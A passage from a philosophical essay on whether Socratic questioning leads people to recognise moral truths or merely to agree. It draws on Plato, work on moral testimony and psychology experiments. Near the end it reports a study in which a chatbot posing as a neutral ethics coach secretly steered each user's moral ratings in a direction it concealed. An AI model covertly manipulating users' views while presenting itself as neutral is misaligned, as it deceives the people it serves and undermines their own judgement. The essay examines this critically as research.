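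Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, gives the best general case for this view. People know some things, such as mathematical truths, without observing them. Whatever reliable process gives them this knowledge might also give them some moral knowledge. Huemer allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may count as knowledge.

That minority is hard to pick out. A mathematician can often support a doubtful intuition with a proof, but Ross admits that he cannot prove his principles to readers who doubt them and can only ask them to reflect again. He finds it fairly easy to tell his own essential convictions from his fallible opinions, but presumably so did many people whose convictions were wrong. He also takes the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, but most such people in Plato's Athens accepted slavery.

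Even secure moral principles would not settle what to do. Ross notes that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, whatever else is true of it. But an act that keeps a promise can still be wrong, because it may also do serious harm. He thinks people can know that both considerations count, but can have only probable opinion about which counts for more.

### Innate or learned moral capacities

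John Mikhail, an American legal scholar and philosopher, compares moral judgement to grammar. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push a man in front of it to save the five. They judge such unfamiliar cases quickly and often cannot explain their judgements. Mikhail argues that children receive too little instruction to have learned the rules behind these judgements, so part of the moral system must be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued similarly about language. If Mikhail is right, a questioner could use such cases to reveal rules that people already follow.

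Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, doubts that anyone needs an innate moral faculty. Before a child could use an inborn grammar, she would have to pick out speech from other sounds, divide it into units and guess what adults are referring to. She learns all this with little instruction, so general learning must be more powerful than the argument for innateness assumes. Railton describes experiments in which the brains of resting rats rehearse routes through a maze, including short cuts the rats have never taken. He thinks people build similar models of what helps and harms others, and can use them to reach moral views that differ from their community's.

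Both accounts would explain how respondents can judge new cases correctly before they can define anything, as Gentzler's defence of the elenchus requires. Railton's has the advantage of explaining how someone could come to disagree with the people who raised him. But neither shows that the judgements are true. As Railton puts it in discussing Hume, "innateness is not validity", and people can also learn mistakes. The comparison with grammar fails here because a whole society can be wrong about slavery, whereas the speakers of a language cannot all be wrong about its grammar, since their usage determines what is grammatical.

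### Considered judgements

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls began from considered judgements rather than any special faculty. People make these judgements when they are calm, informed and confident and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then work towards reflective equilibrium, much as Socrates and Hippias did with the fine. Where a judgement conflicts with a principle, they revise whichever seems less credible, and no judgement is exempt. Rawls wanted people to consider rival theories as well as the one they started with.

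Reflective equilibrium is the most natural modern successor to the elenchus. It gives Charmides a way to proceed after a contradiction, and it reduces the influence of interests by leaving out judgements that people make when they stand to gain. But a consistent set of moral beliefs can be wholly wrong. Davidson's argument that most of anyone's beliefs must be true would rule this out, but that argument is weakest in ethics. Considering rival theories helps only if people can recognize the better one, and they will judge it by the convictions they already have.

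### Does questioning only draw out a person's upbringing?

Meno could vouch that nobody had taught the slave geometry, because the slave was born in his house (85d–e). He could not have said the same about justice, because the slave had heard all his life what was right, shameful and expected of him. If the slave had answered well about justice, he might only have been repeating what his masters had taught him.

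An upbringing can teach the truth. Children learn correct multiplication tables by rote, but they can also check them with pebbles. Huemer explains why a moral upbringing is harder to check. Moral beliefs vary so much between cultures that growing up in a culture is not generally a reliable way to get true ones. People cannot show that their own culture is an exception by appealing to moral beliefs it gave them, because that argument would be circular.

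Imagine a young Athenian called Philon who has grown up with slaves and thinks it right to own them. He also believes the following:

- Slaves cannot reason well enough to run their own lives, which is why free men may own them.
- It would have been a terrible injustice if the Spartans had enslaved his sisters at the end of the recent war, as some of them had considered doing.
- It is wrong to beat a slave who has done nothing.

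Questions can achieve a good deal here. Philon has just watched Meno's slave correct two mistakes and follow an argument about areas. He has to admit that the slave can reason, and that he has never tested other slaves. If he now says that the winners of a war may enslave the losers, the questioner can ask whether that would include his sisters. If he says that custom makes slavery right, the questioner can ask whether a Spartan custom would have made it right to enslave them. Philon's own beliefs have then undermined every reason he offered. He may conclude that nobody should own another person, and be able to say why.

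But he does not have to. He may reply that Athenians are born to be free and foreigners are not, and that no amount of cleverness changes this. Or he may take back what he said about his sisters, and call their enslavement a disaster but not an injustice, like drowning in a storm. If he holds either view consistently, no questioner can derive from his beliefs that slavery is wrong. Vlastos's Socrates would assume that Philon has other true beliefs that expose the error, but nothing in the conversation guarantees that he does.

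Questioning could even make Philon worse. He thinks it wrong to beat a slave without cause, but he also thinks that a slave is his property and that he may treat his property as he likes. Once someone points out the conflict, he can resolve it by accepting limits on his rights as an owner or by deciding that such beatings are not wrong after all.

Aristotle's case shows that this worry is realistic. Few people have examined their beliefs more thoroughly than he did, and in his *Politics* he discussed the arguments of people who thought slavery contrary to nature. Yet he defended slavery and, in a passage Huemer quotes, described the just way of acquiring slaves as a kind of hunting or war.

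Philon's best hope is to learn something that his upbringing left out. People who had been slaves could tell him what it was like, and he might be unable to keep his view after hearing them. Questions can prepare him to listen, but they cannot draw this knowledge out of him, because he does not have it. Meno's slave could have told Meno what slavery was like, but Socrates asked him only about squares.

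Huemer thinks history shows that people aren't limited to the values they were raised with. In the past two centuries slavery, once common and respectable, has become illegal in every country. Torture and killing have declined over a longer period, and European murder rates have fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He argues that values have moved in this direction because people have gradually recognized that it is right.

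Other causes could produce much of the same trend. Trade and technology have made societies more alike, people have learned from disastrous wars, and large societies need rules that help strangers cooperate. People may also have noticed inconsistencies in their own views, as Philon did. This last explanation gives Socratic questioning a part in moral progress without requiring that anyone perceived a moral truth. The history is good evidence that societies can revise what they teach their children, but Huemer has to rely on the liberal values he is trying to support to count those revisions as progress.

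### Evolution and moral truth

Even if people could set aside everything their parents taught them, they would still have the tendencies that evolution gave them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Parents who cared for their children, for example, left more descendants than parents who did not. Realists, for whom moral truths do not depend on what anyone values, have to say how these truths are related to the evolutionary influences, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad:

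- If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led people to the truth. Street compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer.
- If there is a relation, it is presumably that grasping moral truths helped people's ancestors survive. But there is a simpler explanation. Caring for children helped the children survive, whether or not it was true that parents ought to care for them.

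Her argument allows for another kind of moral truth, one that depends on what people value. Socratic questioning would be well suited to finding such truths, since it works out what a person's own values commit him to. But on this view, if Philon's values were fully consistent and supported slavery, it would be hard to say what he had got wrong.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies for the realist by considering two cases. Either pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, or they are not. If they are, evolution has led people towards the truth by making them enjoy and value pleasure and dislike and avoid pain. This could happen without selection for true moral beliefs. If they are not, people are badly wrong about value, and the realist should accept that. The dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry about moral knowledge in either case.

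This shows that a belief with an evolutionary cause can still be reliable, but not which of the two cases is the actual one. People who say that pain is obviously bad are relying on the kind of judgement that Street questions. But nobody can defend all their judgements without using some of them, and few are harder to doubt than the judgement that pain is bad. Philon himself would grant it, so a questioner could begin there. The questioner would then have to ask whether a slave's pain matters as much as a sister's. Evolution is little help with that question, because it has favoured people who put their own families first.

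## What separates recognizing a moral truth from agreeing to it?

Suppose Philon finally tells his questioner that slavery is wrong. He may have come to see why, or he may have run out of replies and given in. Plato discusses this difference in the *Gorgias*, where Gorgias, who teaches rhetoric, tells Socrates that it produces persuasion.

### Two kinds of persuasion

Socrates then gets Gorgias to separate learning from believing (454c–455a). The two must differ because there can be false belief but no false knowledge. Yet a teacher of arithmetic persuades his pupils, just as an orator persuades a crowd, so one kind of persuasion gives people knowledge and another gives them only belief. Gorgias agrees that orators in court produce only belief about what is just and unjust. Socrates adds that nobody could teach a crowd such important matters in so short a time.

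Gorgias boasts that he has persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when their doctors could not (456b). The patients were presumably better off, but they knew no more about medicine than before, and Gorgias could probably have talked them out of the treatment just as easily.

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato uses a jury to show that a true belief can fall short of knowledge (201a–c). Socrates imagines jurors trying a robbery they did not see. A water clock limits the speeches, so the speakers can persuade the jurors but cannot teach them what happened. Jurors who reach the right verdict this way have a true belief without knowledge.

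Myles Burnyeat thought that Socrates gives two conflicting reasons why the jurors lack knowledge. If they lack it because time is short, more time should help, but it would make no difference if only an eyewitness can know what happened. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates requires an eyewitness only for some facts, and that people can learn others from a teacher. In his view, eyewitnesses and learners both get things right through an ability of their own. The jurors instead believe whatever the better speaker makes them believe, as a hypnotist's subject might come to believe that there are fifteen planets. Athenian jurors heard set speeches and could not question the speakers closely, so this comparison is fairer than it may seem, even though jurors can weigh evidence.

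Without having witnessed anything, a person can see why one should not return a mad friend's weapons, so moral questions seem to be the kind that a learner can work out. Unlike the jurors, the people Socrates questions can also object, ask what a word means or take back an earlier answer. But they might not do so, and Socrates still chooses the questions. If Philon would have said yes to whatever a skilful questioner led up to, his answer reflects the questioner's ability and not his own.

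Philon cannot settle this by asking himself how sure he feels, because a man with a false opinion believes that he knows, as Socrates points out in the *Theaetetus* (200a).

### Why taking someone's word seems wrong

Modern philosophers discuss a similar difference in debates about moral testimony, which is telling someone that a thing is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it "pure" when no reasons come with it. Her best-known example is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realizes that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He is happy to rely on the map app but thinks something is wrong with relying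 on the moral one. This is puzzling, because a reliable moral app would give its users true moral beliefs.

Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether other people share this unease. She recruited 451 people in the United States and told some that Eleanor became a vegetarian on her friend's word, and others that Eleanor first thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), people's feelings about Eleanor averaged 2.9 when she deferred and 3.6 when she thought for herself. In a second experiment, with 901 people, the friend sometimes gave advice about cooking meat instead. People felt the same about Eleanor whether she trusted the cooking advice or looked into it herself.

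Brick reports that Andow (2019), in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, found that people were less willing to call a moral belief knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience, but made no such distinction for ordinary factual beliefs. So philosophers are not the only people who feel this unease. The unease could be mistaken, and it is mild, since the average feeling about the Eleanor who deferred was close to neutral.

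### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Suppose the reason is that farming makes animals suffer too much. On Hills's account, Eleanor understands this if she accepts both the claim and the reason, and can do six things:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong.
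2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for example about fur farms.
5. Give the right reason when she hears that eating meat is wrong.
6. Give the right reason when she hears a similar claim, for example that wearing fur is wrong.

Her friend cannot give her these abilities just by telling her the answer. She has to practise, as she would to learn to swim. Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and partly because it lets them act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not because of what makes it right.

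The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that this account is too narrow, partly because it neglects first-hand experience. A woman whose classmates once bullied her may spot bullying at once but explain poorly what is wrong with it. She seems to understand something that an articulate student of ethics could miss. But telling bullying from teasing in case after case is also an ability, so the example counts only against requiring explanation.

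### When deferring is reasonable

In an earlier paper, *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), Sliwa argues that there is nothing wrong with moral testimony as such. People often have good reason to trust someone else's moral judgement over their own. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more. They want the answer to be yes, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. Other people lack skill at moral judgement, as an inexperienced doctor lacks skill at reading X-rays. In an example from Karen Jones that Hills discusses, Peter opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he cannot see their reasons. Sliwa adds that further thought can make things worse by giving biased people a chance to reason their way out of good advice.

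She explains the unease about Eleanor differently. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so another equally trustworthy friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. Eleanor is like someone who owns a painting that may be a Monet and cannot settle whether it is genuine by believing one expert when the experts are divided.

This explains only part of the unease. Even if everyone agreed about meat, an Eleanor who had always believed that eating it was wrong, without knowing why, would still be missing something. Hills accepts that some people should do as others tell them, just as someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not try to drink in moderation. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her, grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, but doubts that people would understand more by ignoring a reliable adviser. The two sides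 are therefore closer than they seem. Deferring can be a sensible way to get a true opinion, but it is not the same as seeing why the opinion is true.

### Testimony in the form of questions

Now suppose Eleanor's friend only asks questions. Would it be wrong to hurt a dog badly for fun? Eleanor says yes. Does a pig feel less pain than a dog? She doesn't think so. Is the taste of bacon a much better reason than fun? She hesitates, says no, and agrees that it is wrong to eat bacon from pigs that have suffered.

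For Hills, it matters what Eleanor can do after this conversation. *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019) distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives students first-hand knowledge, and questions can do either. If Eleanor saw that the same reason applied to the dog and the pig, she was using the abilities that Hills describes. If she gave her last answer because her friend plainly expected it, the question worked just like pure testimony.

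On Sliwa's view, following the friend's lead could be reasonable if the friend were a better judge and the question were not controversial. But Eleanor may not realize that she is deferring. If her friend had told her that eating bacon was wrong, Eleanor could have asked herself whether to trust her friend on this subject. A friend who only asks questions seems to rely only on Eleanor's answers, so Eleanor has less reason to wonder whether the friend is biased. Sliwa's defence of deference therefore does not easily extend to people who mistake deference for their own judgement.

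Trust can also help people think. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* contrasts deferential testimony with cooperative testimony, which can give people understanding. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who deliberate together may need to defer to each other a little, and that too much trust in oneself can derail the discussion. Peter might accept the women's judgement of one remark, then look for what the next one has in common with it, and so move from guided agreement to recognition.

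### Six tests

Plato and the modern debate suggest six ways to test whether Eleanor has recognized something or merely agreed. Each of them can mislead.

**Someone who recognizes a moral truth keeps her view when the question is reworded.** Socrates thought that the slave would need to answer the same questions in many forms before he had knowledge. Wording affects moral judgements. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) describe a famous experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and 72% chose the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people being saved, but only 22% did when it was described as 400 dying. McDonald and colleagues collected 146 experiments on moral judgement, with nearly 50,000 participants. When separate groups read the two wordings, their answers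 differed by an average of half a standard deviation, or about a fifth of one after correcting for publication bias. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people can reverse which of two acts they judge more moral when the method of asking changes.

People's answers can also change when the wording stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How stable are moral judgments*, asked people about the same dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 14% of the ratings changed enough that people no longer made the same judgement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found no evidence that reflection was often the cause, and the changes tended not to last. But a view that never changes may just be a prejudice. Many Athenians, for example, would have defended slavery no matter how they were asked about it.

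**She can say why she holds it.** This test comes from Socrates' remark that people tie down a true opinion by working out the reason, and Hills also requires people to explain their views. But people can argue fluently for views they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers people had just written on a survey about moral issues. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said. The test can also fail people who, like the woman who recognizes bullying, understand more than they can put into words.

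**She can apply her view to a new case.** Hills requires this too, and the geometry experiment shows why, since many teenagers who had answered the last question correctly could not double another square. It helps to include a case where the reason is absent, such as eating a wild deer that died at once in a road accident. If Eleanor objects just as strongly, she may have learned a rule about meat without grasping the point about suffering. But she may also have a second reason, such as respect for dead animals, that her questioner has not thought of. People can apply false principles to new cases as well. Callicles, for example, could judge any city by his view that the strong deserve more.

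One sign that Eleanor has recognized a moral truth, and not just agreed to it, is that her view survives a questioner who argues the other way. Socrates trusted his conclusions about injustice because nobody he met could overturn them. A second friend might ask Eleanor whether it is wrong to eat a pig that lived well and would never have been born if nobody ate pork. She could reply that she objects only to eating pigs that have suffered. But some people keep a view out of stubbornness, as Callicles did, and others give one up because they miss an ambiguity, as Charmides did. Eleanor may also be too easily persuaded because she likes bacon.

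**Her view does not depend on the questioner's authority.** Hills describes deference as judging purely on the basis of someone else's judgement. Eleanor's friend could test for deference by saying that she was only practising for a debate and has no opinion about meat. If Eleanor then gives up her belief, it probably rested on her friend's judgement. Some dependence is reasonable. Hills thinks it is fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer. If the friend had invented the facts about pigs, Eleanor should think again, however well she had followed the reasoning. A view that doesn't depend on the questioner can still rest on the authority of parents or priests.

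**The method does not lead equally well to the opposite conclusion.** This tests the questioning and applies Sliwa's point about controversy to questioners. If an equally skilful friend could have convinced Eleanor that eating bacon is fine with the same kind of questions, her conclusion depends on which friend she happened to meet. Finding out would require trying the method on many people, with questioners pushing in each direction. But a method may lead everyone to the same conclusion because they all share a mistake. And where there are strong reasons on both sides, honest questioning may lead thoughtful people to different answers.

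### Understanding the reasons and being right

If Eleanor passed all six tests, she would very probably understand the reasons for her view and hold it because of them. But her view could still be false. Suppose she has a brother who agrees that pigs suffer but thinks their pain counts for much less than human enjoyment. He can explain this view, apply it to fur, answer objections and keep to it no matter who questions him. He and Eleanor cannot both be right about bacon. They disagree about how much an animal's pain matters, and each can pass the tests with a different answer. Neither can check that answer the way Meno's slave could check his, by counting squares.

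Hills defines understanding as requiring truth, so nobody can understand why eating meat is wrong unless it is wrong. Similarly, nobody can recognize a claim as true unless it is true. If the brother is right, Eleanor has not recognized anything, even though she reasons as well as he does.

McDonald and colleagues argue that psychologists cannot show that a moral belief is justified, because that is not a scientific question. But psychologists can show that a way of judging is unreliable if it responds to things everyone agrees are irrelevant. For example, if Eleanor condemns eating bacon under one description and approves of it under another that means the same, one of her judgments is mistaken, whether or not eating bacon is wrong.

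Understanding her reasons also makes it easier for Eleanor to correct herself. If she learns that oysters feel no pain, she can see that her objection to bacon does not apply to them. If she had only taken her friend's word that eating animals is wrong, she would have to ask her friend about oysters.

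## What happens to people's moral views when they are questioned?

Psychologists have measured how people's moral views change after they consider a hard case, take a philosophy course or talk with a chatbot. Researchers usually ask people to rate an act or a principle before and after the experience, or compare people who had the experience with people who did not. A changed rating may mean that people recognized a moral truth or only that they were led to agree, so what else the researchers checked matters more than how far the ratings moved.

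### One counterexample

Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should always "take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". This is a utilitarian principle, one that judges acts by how much good they do overall. Most people also think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient, even to save five others with his organs. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested how considering the surgeon's case affects people's belief in the principle.

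In the first experiment, 195 people online judged six short stories and then used a slider to rate their agreement with several statements, including the principle. About half of them judged the story about the surgeon last, and they agreed with the principle less than the others did. Among the 67 who came back about six hours later, the two groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations at first and by 0.59 after the delay.

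In a second experiment, which 117 people finished, some participants rated the principle only after the six hours, so nobody had prompted them to compare it with their verdict on the surgeon. Those who had read about him still agreed with it less than those who had not. If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be a 67% chance that the one who had not read the story agreed more strongly.

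This experiment is the closest to an elenchus, because the participants' own verdict on a case conflicted with a principle they would otherwise have accepted. Nobody argued with them or pointed out the conflict, and the other stories and statements hid the experiment's purpose, so they probably did not change their answers to please anyone. About two thirds of the participants dropped out before the second part, though their first ratings were similar to those of the people who stayed.

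It is less clear what changed. Horne and colleagues admit that people may read "whatever means necessary" in a weaker sense that does not bring killing to mind. Someone who never thought surgeons could kill their patients may only have noticed that the sentence allowed it, in which case he corrected his reading of the principle and not his moral view. Charmides missed this distinction when Socrates switched from "quietly" to "slowly". And if utilitarians are right about the surgeon, the participants gave up a true principle because they kept a false belief about the case.

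The order of the cases can also affect which belief people give up. In the trolley cases, people who first consider pushing the man are more likely to condemn diverting the trolley too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of such cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. It even influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is a problem for Socratic questioning because the questioner chooses the order.

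### A semester of philosophy

*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 Princeton students who were taking introductory moral philosophy with 62 who were not. At the start and end of the semester, the students gave their views on 12 controversies, including abortion, eating meat and reparations for slavery. The philosophy students' views changed by about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did. Compared with the other students, they also grew more confident, and their self-reported reliance shifted from intuition towards deliberation.

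The students who changed their views most tended to be those who had come to rely less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but not with greater change in views. Oktar and colleagues conclude that reasons can change moral views, but mainly by leading people to discount their intuitions. If so, the course worked somewhat like the purge in the *Sophist*, except that the students became more confident, not humbler.

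The evidence for this explanation is thin. The link between intuition and changed views was weak, the students had chosen their own courses, and they judged their own reliance on intuition. Half of the philosophy students also reflected each week on how intuition can mislead people. That should have strengthened the effect if the explanation is right, but it made no clear difference, perhaps because the groups were too small. The main measure was how far views moved in either direction, so it cannot show whether the views improved.

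Reflection can also make people pay more attention to moral rules. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, people who thought about their reasons before judging a dilemma were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on their intuitions.

The best evidence that teaching affects what people do comes from Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer's *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, joined a 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers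 also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among larger purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

These students acted on their view, rather than merely telling a researcher what he wanted to hear. But people can act on a view without understanding it, and the Eleanor who took her friend's word also became a vegetarian. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors could not say which part of the teaching had made the difference. Some students may have followed the argument, while others may have reacted to the video or gone along with their teacher.

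### Reasons that change few minds

In other experiments, reasons made little difference. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then showed them reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. People were somewhat more likely to switch after seeing only opposing reasons, but most kept their first decision whichever reasons they saw. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

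Horne and colleagues suggest that their results were different because people can dismiss or distort outside evidence, but in the surgeon case two of their own beliefs conflict. This would favour Socrates' method over lecturing. To test it properly, researchers would have to state an objection to some people and draw the same objection out of others with questions.

Jonathan Haidt's experiments on moral dumbfounding come closer to a cross-examination. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, describe the best-known one. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first 20% of participants said this was acceptable. The others mostly objected that incest causes harm, and the experimenter replied that nobody in the story was harmed.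 By the end only 32% found it acceptable. Many of the rest admitted they had no good reason left but still said it was wrong. In a later study with eight stories, between 7% and 60% of people reacted this way, depending on the story.

Haidt concluded that people's moral judgements come mostly from quick emotional reactions and that they find reasons afterwards. Critics reply that the participants may have had a good reason that the experimenter was wrong to dismiss. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that most people did not believe the siblings' relationship would be unaffected. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong add that an act can be wrong because it is risky, even if it turns out well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. In one of their experiments, 238 people considered a version of the story about cousins, and those who thought harm more likely also judged the act more wrong (a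 correlation of 0.64). In another, drawing attention to harms that could have happened made people's judgements harsher.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that people may endorse a reason when someone offers it without having based their judgement on it. They found few participants who endorsed the reason, mentioned it unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. This standard is fair and close to two of the tests for Eleanor, but it is demanding, since people can respond to a risk without being able to say so.

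In the survey that used a magic trick, people even gave reasons for answers that were not their own. This is an example of what psychologists call choice blindness. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes a version in which participants made simple right-or-wrong judgements, then saw the opposite of their own answer when they reread a description.

Thomas Strandberg, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues used the same trick on political attitudes in 2018, in two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants' own views shifted towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was larger among those who had also explained why they held the view. Since people can talk themselves into an opinion that began as a trick and go on holding it, it is risky to treat a lasting change of view, or a good explanation of it, as proof that someone has recognized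 a truth.

### A chatbot that works by questions

Researchers can now use chatbots to study long series of questions and answers with many people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot that resembles a Socratic questioner. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot tried to change their rating in four of the conversations and chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

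The researchers instructed the persuasive chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", ask people for their reasons, offer comparisons and end each turn with a question. If someone's rating was below 5, it brought up points such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. If the rating was above 5, it brought up the person's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the damage could be undone. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was told never to reveal which way it was pushing.

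The main analysis covers 26 people who experienced both directions and came back after two weeks. Their average ratings were:

| Acts | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but asking them directly would have been a better test.

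The chatbot's success in moving ratings both up and down counts against recognition because it chose the direction based on each student's first rating, not on anything about the manager. Suppose one student gives the manager a 4 and another gives him a 6. The chatbot leads the first to think about the harm of favouritism and the second to think about the pressures on managers. Had their first ratings been reversed, it would have led each to the other's considerations. The upward and downward shifts don't contradict each other, since if the right rating for an act were 6, someone who moved from 3 to 4 and someone who moved from 8 to 7 would both have come closer to it.

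Each student may still have learned something, since favouritism does cause harm and managers do face pressure. But each heard mainly one side from a chatbot that posed as neutral. People who had weighed both sides would be much better placed to judge the manager.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again, an effect called regression to the mean. For example, a student who gives an 8 on a day when she is feeling severe will probably give a lower rating next time.

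One of Teng and colleagues' comparisons does not account for ratings drifting towards the middle. For acts that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot, a move in the chatbot's direction counted as positive, whether the rating rose or fell. For the other acts, a rise counted as positive and a fall as negative. Drift would therefore add up in the first group and mostly cancel out in the second, even if the chatbot had no effect.

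Teng and colleagues also ran a better check by separating the control acts that people had first rated above 5 from those below 5. Neither group's ratings changed reliably during the session, but the ratings the chatbot was trying to change did, so the immediate effect seems real. The lasting effect is less certain. Over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started above 5 also fell, while the ratings the chatbot had made more lenient stayed about the same. They treat this as evidence that the chatbot's influence lasted, but it also narrowed the difference in how far the two sets of ratings had fallen. Comparing the total change since the first rating in both sets would measure how much of the effect remained.

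The students' views about punishment changed much less. If they had come to see that an act was worse than they thought, one might expect them to want a harsher penalty. They did two weeks later, but not straight after the conversation, and the push for leniency had no clear effect on their views about punishment. This is only weak evidence against recognition, because people can think an act very wrong without wanting anyone punished for it.

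### Two chatbots with opposite moral theories

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning each person to one of two chatbots. One argued from utilitarian principles and the other from deontological ones, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

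Ten of the dilemmas set a harmful act against a greater benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the harm does too little good to justify it, so both theories condemn it. Lyu and colleagues used people's answers to calculate two scores for each person. Let *C* be the share of harmful acts someone rejects when the theories agree, and *I* the share she rejects when they disagree. The standard formulas are:

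- Utilitarian score: *U* = *C* − *I*
- Deontological score: *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that both utilitarianism and deontology condemn, and six of the ten on which the theories disagree, has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Her deontological score is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86. The utilitarian score measures how much a greater benefit sways her, and the deontological score measures how often she rejects harm when benefits do not determine her answer.

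Each chatbot raised people's scores for its own theory and left their scores for the other theory about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The groups started out alike, so regression to the mean cannot explain these differences. Where the two chatbots led people to opposite verdicts on the same dilemma, at most one verdict can be right, and people had been randomly assigned to hear the case for one or the other.

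Lyu and colleagues think the lasting change shows that people had internalized the arguments. But people also kept the political views that Strandberg and his colleagues had tricked them into. Lyu's participants may also have remembered some of their answers, since they saw the same 20 dilemmas each time.

The second study, with 274 people in the United States, came closer to testing transfer. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of the policies. The researchers had predicted this because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

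The effect of the deontological chatbot looks more like caution than understanding. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and harsh interrogation of terrorists. Someone who had grasped that it is wrong to use people merely as means might oppose compulsory organ donation, but would not have the same reason to oppose letting patients choose to die. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to a tendency to avoid approving anything that might be wrong. They randomly assigned people to chatbots, not to scores, so their estimates rely on the assumption that the higher scores caused the opposition.

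### How many people reverse their judgements?

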